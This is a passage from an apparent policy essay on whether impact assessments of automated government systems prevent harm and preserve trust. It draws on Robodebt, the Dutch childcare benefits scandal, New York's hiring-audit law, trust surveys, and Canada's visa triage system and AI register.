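| Approval, early 2015 | A briefing to ministers that the law would have to change | Left averaging out of the Cabinet submission and wrote that no new law was needed |
| Pilot, 2015 | About 60% of the people contacted did not respond | Dropped a draft briefing for the head of the department |
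| Launch, September 2016 | Known software faults, and no user testing of the screens | Sent 20,000 letters a week |
| Operation, 2017 to 2019 | Complaints, tribunal rulings and outside lawyers' draft advice against averaging | Defended the scheme until November 2019 |

An assessment could have caught the fault at the idea stage. The department's 2014 analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the debts staff calculated by hand. Most of the errors overstated what people owed, according to *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt* (O'Brien and Chen, 2024). Almost any accuracy threshold set in advance would have stopped the project there. The pilot was a second chance to catch the fault, because the system would average the incomes of people who did not respond.

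But the department's problem was more an unwillingness to use information than a lack of it. The legal advice came from lawyers at another department, Social Services. There is no evidence that it reached Human Services in November 2014, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings*, but Social Services passed on its objections two months later. Human Services then removed the references to averaging from the draft. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled Social Services during this process, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

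Automation caused a bad method to harm people on a mass scale. Staff had reviewed about 20,000 income mismatches a year, and the new system sent that many letters every week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion, slightly more than it had hoped to save with the whole package of measures. Some families said the scheme had contributed to a relative's suicide.

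I doubt an ordinary impact assessment would have prevented this. The officials who removed averaging from a Cabinet submission could have left it out of an assessment too. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of them aimed at preventing concealment. For example, it recommended that departments attach legal advice to their proposals and let independent experts examine the rules in automated systems. O'Brien and Chen report that the government accepted 56 at least in principle, but conceded that they would not be enough by themselves to prevent a repeat.

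### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents a childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether they were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to pick out risky applications for staff to review. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the staff who reviewed high-scoring cases were not told why the scores were high.

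The worst harm came afterwards, when the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back from parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000. The €500 shortfall could lead to a bill for €10,000. A separate fraud team also stopped payments to entire groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare.

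In its December 2020 report on the affair, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), a parliamentary committee concluded that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The highest administrative court had upheld the all-or-nothing repayments until 2019. The government resigned in January 2021.

An assessment could have caught the two faults at different stages. Anyone reviewing the data would have questioned the nationality indicator, and a comparison of error rates by nationality would have shown its effect. The repayment rule needed attention earlier, at the idea stage, when someone could have asked what would happen to a parent who made a small mistake. Testing the model would not have revealed that problem, because the rule was just as harsh on parents whom staff had picked by hand.

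Here too, there was a warning from inside the organisation. In a March 2017 memo, a legal adviser at the tax authority wrote that it had treated one group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Managers did not follow the advice, and parliament did not see the memo until October 2020. In an August 2017 report on more than 200 of these families, the National Ombudsman also called for compensation, but most victims waited years longer for it.

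The tax authority did start a formal privacy assessment of another system, a list of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. The Data Protection Authority fined it over the list in 2022, partly for waiting more than a year to ask its own data protection officer for advice on that assessment.

### New York's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 gives researchers an unusual chance to check whether assessments are done, because employers must publish them. Employers in the city may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions without a bias audit and a notice to candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which has enforced the law since July 2023. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. If a tool passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a common rule of thumb in US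 employment law, a ratio below 0.8 warrants further review. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio well below 0.8 and keep using the tool.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for audit reports and notices from 391 employers in the autumn of 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Even among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, they found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices.

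The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets this test, and outsiders lack the information to challenge them. The researchers call this "null compliance", because a missing audit could mean a violation, an exempt tool or no tool. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers' enquiries, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The law did lead one employer to avoid using its tools for New York jobs, but applicants elsewhere still face the same tools.

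The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would score below 0.8. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a good reason to withhold a bad ratio, since it could help someone sue them. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and 38 of those do not publish. The public then sees 62 audits, only two of which have a ratio below 0.8.

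At least 116 audits were public by early November 2024, but enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law, Local Law 144, stayed weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective", citing problems with complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found almost none (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The city has agreed to most of the recommendations, but it has a similar problem with its own systems because it relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use (Route Fifty, *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance*, 2026).

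None of this shows whether the law has made hiring fairer. *Null Compliance* concludes that researchers cannot tell whether discrimination has fallen, risen or just become harder to monitor.

### What older kinds of assessment achieved

Environmental assessment has been used for more than 50 years. United States law requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not require them to avoid those effects. The Supreme Court held in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Assessment still changed some decisions. *Making Bureaucracies Think* (Taylor, 1984) studied the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service and found that assessment had most influence where an agency employed environmental specialists and outsiders could challenge its work, including in court. *The Interminable Issue of Effectiveness* (Cashmore et al., 2004) reviewed research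 from several countries and concluded that assessment had limited influence on designs and approvals, mainly because assessors worked apart from decision-makers.

The quality of a privacy assessment also depends on who does it. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) compared two US departments that planned to use radio chips in travel documents. Both had the same legal duty to do a privacy assessment. Homeland Security, which had an experienced privacy officer with some independence, took the assessment seriously, while the State Department's was perfunctory.

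These studies are about decisions, and the best evidence on harm itself comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these auditors often reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In a two-year experiment, the researchers randomly selected some factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories reduced their pollution.

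The experiment supports all three claims, but only for a harm that instruments can measure. It changed several things at once, so it is unclear which mattered most. Gujarat had a legal limit that the regulator could enforce, and the new auditors did not depend on the factory for their fee. New York's hiring law has neither feature, because the employer hires the auditor and the law sets no minimum ratio. I expect AI audits on the Gujarat model would do more good than a longer questionnaire.

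### The main criticisms

Critics often complain that assessment turns into paperwork. Galdon Clavell and colleagues argue that almost all of the 74 or more existing lists of AI risks name risks without showing how to test for them. They work for a company that sells audits, but the New York results are consistent with their argument. Evidence from surgery is more worrying. In a 2009 study of eight hospitals in eight countries, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% after surgical teams adopted a safety checklist. A 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals found no significant fall in deaths after they were required to adopt checklists, although the hospitals reported using the checklists in almost every operation.

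Written records can help people hold officials to account. The Robodebt inquiry could establish who knew what because it obtained more than 958,000 documents, but it came too late for the people with false debts. It is better to ask for fewer descriptions and more results, such as the share of wrongful flags that caseworkers clear, because results are harder to fake.

A more serious objection is that assessment can legitimise a project that should not exist. The Australian departments deceived the Ombudsman, who then concluded in his 2017 report that Robodebt's rules reflected the law. Ministers used the report against their critics for two years, so the review may have prolonged the scheme.

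Defenders of assessment can point to Amsterdam, where testing and a pilot led the city to drop its welfare model. The difference seems to be what the reviewer sees and what happens after a bad result. The Ombudsman relied on what the departments chose to tell him. Amsterdam ran the tests itself, published much about them, and had an official who was willing to stop the project. Critics are right to suspect that the decision has already been made if a reviewer can only suggest improvements.

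Assessment also takes time, and delaying a good system does harm. The benefits agency's old manual checks wrongly stopped 1,500 payments a year. With the stricter threshold and careful caseworkers, the new model would wrongly stop 297 a year. Every six months of delay therefore means that about 600 more honest people lose their payments. This harm is easy to overlook because nobody blames an assessor for errors in the old process.

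In the agency's first design, however, every flag stopped payment, which would have wronged 4,950 people a year, or 1,725 more every six months than the old checks. If the agency does not know which kind of system it has, and would notice a bad one within six months, a six-month assessment that reliably finds the fault is worthwhile when the chance of a bad system is above about 26%. If a bad system would run for four years, as Robodebt did, that threshold drops to about 4%. Delay is a good reason to keep assessments short for systems that the organisation can easily watch and reverse, but a poor reason to skip them where errors stay hidden.

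The last common criticism is that assessors cannot foresee novel effects. They also have a poor record of predicting familiar ones. In *How Accurate Are Environmental Impact Predictions?*, Buckley (1991) compared testable predictions from Australian environmental statements with later measurements and found an average accuracy of 44%. Predictions were less accurate where the damage was greater than expected. The effects of a chatbot with millions of users are probably harder to predict than those of a mine.

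But neither benefits scandal involved a novel effect. Lawyers and front-line staff had described Robodebt's central flaws before the full launch, and they needed only the law and a payslip to identify them. Their predictions would have been enough if anyone had acted on them. For new effects, an organisation has to rely more on small pilots, monitoring and the ability to switch a system off. An assessment can at least check that these are in place.

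### How researchers could measure the effect

The most convincing study would randomise which organisations are assessed first. Suppose 40 councils use similar fraud models, but reviewers can assess only 20 of them this year. A ministry could choose those 20 at random and assess the rest next year, without lengthening the average wait.

Independent investigators would then examine a random sample of applications at all 40 councils, without knowing which councils had been through an assessment. They should not rely on complaints or reported incidents, because a council that improves its letters after an assessment may get more appeals and so appear to be doing worse. To have a good chance of detecting a fall in the false-positive rate from 5% to 4%, the study would need about 6,700 honest applications from each half, and more if the councils differed a lot from one another. A fall of that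 size would spare 990 people a year from wrongful flags at the benefits agency.

Researchers could also compare error rates on either side of existing cut-offs. In Canada, a project that scores 51% must have a person make the final decision and one that scores 50% need not, although the two may be almost identical. A comparison could show what the extra requirement achieves, but too few assessments have been published so far. Departments can also collect a 62nd mitigation point to bring a project below the cut-off, so the projects just below it may not be typical. The EU's date of 2 December 2027 will create a similar divide between old and new systems. It will have a similar weakness, because providers with more to hide have a stronger reason to launch before that date.

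A cheaper experiment would test whether assessments help teams find faults. Researchers could give teams the same project file with known problems planted in it, such as an out-of-date payroll feed and a 9% error rate for one group. Some teams would use an assessment form, and others would discuss the project for the same length of time without one. It would not show whether a manager with a deadline acts on the findings, which was the harder problem in both Australia and the Netherlands.

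An assessment may do the most good by ending a project early, so any of these studies could miss the largest effect if it looked only at systems in use. Researchers would need to list projects when they are first proposed and follow the abandoned ones too. For each abandoned project, they would also need to count the people later harmed by the process that stayed in place instead of the AI system.

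## Whether assessment preserves public trust

Supporters of AI assessment often promise that it will preserve public trust as well as limit harm. However, people's trust in an organisation can change while its actual trustworthiness stays the same, and vice versa. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that the sensible aim is to increase trust in those who are trustworthy, rather than trust in general.

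The benefits agency shows why. With careful review, it stops 897 payments a year, 297 of them by mistake, and about 30 of the people wronged appeal and win. If the agency enclosed a leaflet about its independent reviews and fairness tests, it might reassure people so much that only 15 appealed and won. Trust would rise and the number of mistakes would stay the same, but 15 more honest people would go without their money.

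### What people tell pollsters

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. In advanced economies 39% trusted AI systems, compared with 57% in emerging ones. Each person answered questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Across all four, 70% agreed that regulation "is needed", with country figures ranging from 48% in India to 86% in Finland.

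Only 43% of respondents thought that existing laws and safeguards were adequate. But 83% did not know of any law, regulation or policy on AI in their own country, so many of these answers must reflect a general impression. Among people on high incomes, 69% thought the rules were adequate, compared with 28% of those on low incomes. A benefits agency should therefore be wary of national averages, because its applicants are mostly poorer than the average respondent.

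When Gillespie and colleagues asked survey respondents what would make them "more willing to trust" an AI system, 84% agreed that monitoring its accuracy would, and 84% said the same of letting people override or challenge its output. Assurance by an independent third party came last, at 74%. These figures are weaker support for assessment than they appear to be, because respondents were predicting their own reactions and few would reject a safeguard that requires nothing of them. KPMG, whose member firms sell AI assurance, helped to fund the survey, though the university team did the research independently.

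In a statistical model of the answers, belief in safeguards and confidence in institutions predicted trust much better than anything else. The coefficient was 0.62, compared with 0.23 for expected benefits and −0.08 for perceived risks. The researchers caution that such models show associations, not causes. Someone who already trusts AI may assume that the rules are good.

Two surveys from September 2026, each covering 37 countries, found optimism about AI alongside expectations of job losses. Gallup found that optimism outweighed concern (Diego-Rosell, 2026, *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*) and that positive feelings were more common than negative ones in 34 of the countries (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Pew Research Center found that more people expected AI to cost jobs than to create them (Lippert, 2026, *Globally, More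 People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*). These findings are compatible, since a person can enjoy using a chatbot and still fear for their job. Both surveys also found a lot of worry in richer or Western countries. Comparing countries is difficult, however, because a question that people find clear in one country may confuse them in another (Lau and Nugroho, *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*).

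Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records that the share of people who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products grew from 55% in 2024 to 59% in 2025, while anxiety also grew. In 2026, 47% of Americans aged 18 to 29 told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier, and most Americans had little or no trust in how businesses use it.

*Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) reports on a spring 2024 survey in which majorities in all 11 countries wanted an independent authority for generative AI. Support ranged from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

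People disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* (2025) found that across 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China. In the 2026 survey of more than 50,000 people, respondents in several places, including Malaysia and Pakistan, trusted China most, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI well. Both groups live under the same federal rules, so something other than the quality of those rules must explain much of the gap.

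### What moves trust in experiments

Experiments are better evidence than people's predictions, because researchers randomly vary what they tell people and compare the reactions.

Disclosing AI use tends to lower trust. In *The Transparency Dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, for example a professor who used it for grading. Adding that a human had checked the work did not remove the effect. But trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI, so an organisation that expects to be found out does better to disclose it first. An organisation that doesn't expect to be found out has an incentive to stay silent, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory.

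Explanations can help preserve trust, at least in moderation. Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied 103 students on an online course in which an algorithm adjusted the grades they gave one another. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they received a short explanation of how it worked. A longer explanation that included the raw grades removed the benefit. Grimmelikhuijsen's *Explaining Why the Computer Says No* (2023) used two hypothetical cases similar to those discussed here, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision did more for trust than making the algorithm accessible to outsiders, though the effects were not consistent across the two cases. Publishing an assessment is closer to making the algorithm accessible, the weaker measure.

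Explanations can also lead people to trust a system without good reason. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), a small laboratory study of 30 people, found that explanations containing no information produced about as much trust as real ones.

Certification labels can increase trust in AI, but whether that is good depends on which systems get them. *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023) surveyed 302 people and found that a label made them more willing to trust and use AI, especially when the stakes were high. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2011) found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. The certifier checked little, and dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal.

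The evidence on human review and appeals is mixed. In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge the fairness of an imagined loan decision. Explanations and a right to contest the decision each improved some aspect of perceived fairness, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2020) tested several forms of appeal against social media moderation. None made the decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy than having no appeal.

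Most participants in such studies have little or nothing at stake, and someone who has lost six weeks' income may react differently. The results are also no reason for an agency to drop appeals, because an appeal that restores someone's payment is worth having even if the person remains angry about needing it.

### Canada's visa triage system

Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts temporary resident visa applications by complexity. In some routine cases, the system also determines that the applicant is eligible. An officer then checks whether the person is admissible and makes the final decision. Only officers can refuse an application.

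The department disclosed a lot about the system by the standards of most governments. It published an impact assessment, which used the government's scoring questionnaire and rated the system Level II (moderate impact), and a peer review in which the National Research Council called the approach "excellent, simple and clear". The reviewers suggested trying more complex models, but the department kept its decision trees because they were easier to explain.

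*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the two documents with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. Software sorted the posts into 42 topics, three of which were specifically about this type of visa. The researchers read and coded the roughly 160 posts in those three topics, about 5% of the total, and found three gaps.

| Gap | In the official documents | In the forum posts |
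|---|---|---|
| Understanding decisions | The model is easy to interpret, and the department keeps audit trails | Applicants guess how much money or property is enough |
| Where applicants come from | The same procedures cover everyone | Applicants ask whether their nationality or a US visa makes a difference |
| Waiting | The system has "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms | Delays and refusals disrupt jobs, weddings and family visits |

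One person described a friend who needed a visa for a layover of about four hours. The friend reported having C$1,500 for the stop, but the refusal letter called his assets insufficient. A pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but the department had refused them visas earlier in the year. Although the official assessment treats a refusal as reversible, an approval after the birth would have been too late for her.

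This evidence has serious limits. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion. They could not retrieve deleted posts and had no data on who the posters were. People who were refused a visa or waited a long time have more reason to post than those who got one quickly, and people who read little English or do not use Reddit are probably missing. Applicants also rarely mentioned the algorithm. Officers make every refusal, so complaints about refusals may have nothing to do with the triage system. The study also did not compare waiting times before and after the system was introduced.

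The first gap therefore partly reflects complaints about visa rules. Even a complete explanation of the sorting model would not tell an applicant how much money an officer will consider sufficient. The gap on waiting is more informative because triage directly affects who waits. The department could test the applicants' suspicions by publishing waiting times for each tier and nationality.

The documents support the researchers' criticism better than the posts do. Only nine of the questionnaire's 65 risk questions ask for a longer explanation. The department reported that it had processes for testing bias and resolving data problems, but repeatedly noted that the supporting material was not public, so readers cannot check the results.

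### What public registers leave out

People can look for an assessment only if they know the system exists. Canada published its first government-wide AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the visa research, examined all 409 systems in the register, from 42 organisations. About 86% were for the government's own staff. The entries generally cover what a system does, who built it and what benefit the department hopes for, but about a quarter do not specify the system's data.

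The register has much less on how staff learn to use a system, how uncertain its output is and what staff do with that output. For example, the border agency's tool for helping to flag high-risk travellers and goods draws on 28 banks of personal information, more than any other system in the register, but its entry hardly mentions how officers review the flags. An applicant to the benefits agency would have the same difficulty if an entry described the fraud model in detail but left out what happens after a flag.

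Few entries show a completed impact assessment. Das and colleagues cite a separate count in which only 4% of 303 automated government tools, or about 12, had one that the public could read. The duty covers the automation of administrative decisions, and many of these tools do other work, so the low figure does not prove that departments broke the rules. The register also has no entry under the name Chinook, a tool that immigration officers have used since 2018 to process visa applications faster. Lawyers have complained about Chinook for years, so someone worried about automated visa decisions would probably search for that name first. The department maintains that the tool is based on Microsoft Excel and is not AI.

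The researchers read the register and did not inspect the systems, so a missing description of training does not mean nobody was trained. They argue that selective disclosure may stabilise public trust at first but erode it later. This is plausible, but they did not test it by surveying anyone.

Registers elsewhere have similar weaknesses. Amsterdam and Helsinki were among the first cities to publish one, but Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check kept its claims of success long after the pilot's results had contradicted them. Britain made its transparency records compulsory for central government departments in 2024, but the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025) found only 33 published by January 2025. In the United States, the Small Business Administration left its loan fraud pilot out of its inventory.

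In each case, the organisation that runs the system writes the entry and usually loses nothing by leaving it out or letting it become outdated. A government could change that by refusing to pay for a system until its entry is complete and by having auditors compare the register with a sample of purchase records.

### Who the readers should be

One reply is that assessments should be written for experts rather than applicants. Most bank customers do not read their bank's accounts, but they benefit because auditors, regulators and analysts do. Similarly, a technical file that experts can check may protect applicants better than an easy-to-read summary that nobody can verify.

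This argument has good support. In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the legal basis for SyRI, a government system for detecting welfare fraud, after civil society groups sued. Journalists at FedScoop used published inventories to find missing safeguards and unexplained downgrades in US agencies. An individual applicant could not easily have won that case or found those problems.

But expert readers often do not get the evidence they need. The Dutch government kept SyRI's risk model secret, and the court objected that it could not verify how the system worked. Auditors outside the Canadian government have the same problem with its unpublished bias tests. Experts also cannot tell whether a particular decision is wrong. For example, only the applicant may know that the wages recorded for March belong to someone else with the same name.

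The two kinds of reader therefore need different documents. Auditors, courts and journalists need the full assessment, with test results by group, the limits set in advance and a dated record of changes. Where full publication would help fraudsters, an independent auditor could see the sensitive parts in confidence. Applicants need a page in plain language, in the decision letter itself, because few people search a government website for an assessment they have never heard of. At the benefits agency, the page would cover:

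- what the model did in this case and what the caseworker decided
- the specific information that counted against the applicant
- how often the agency wrongly stops payments, overall and for different groups
- how to appeal, how long it takes and whether payments continue meanwhile

The third item would have to state that about one in three stopped payments belongs to an honest person. Managers would resist printing that figure, and they would probably be right that it lowers trust. Printing it would also give an honest applicant a good reason to appeal.

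The agency could test the page by including it with a random half of its letters for a year, then fully investigating all 897 stopped cases. Each half would contain about 148 honest people. If 15 honest people appealed after the ordinary letter and 30 after the new one, the difference would probably not be due to chance. The agency should also check whether appeals rose as much among people who had committed fraud. If appeals rose less in that group, the page would have helped applicants judge when to trust the decision, even if a survey found that they liked the agency less.
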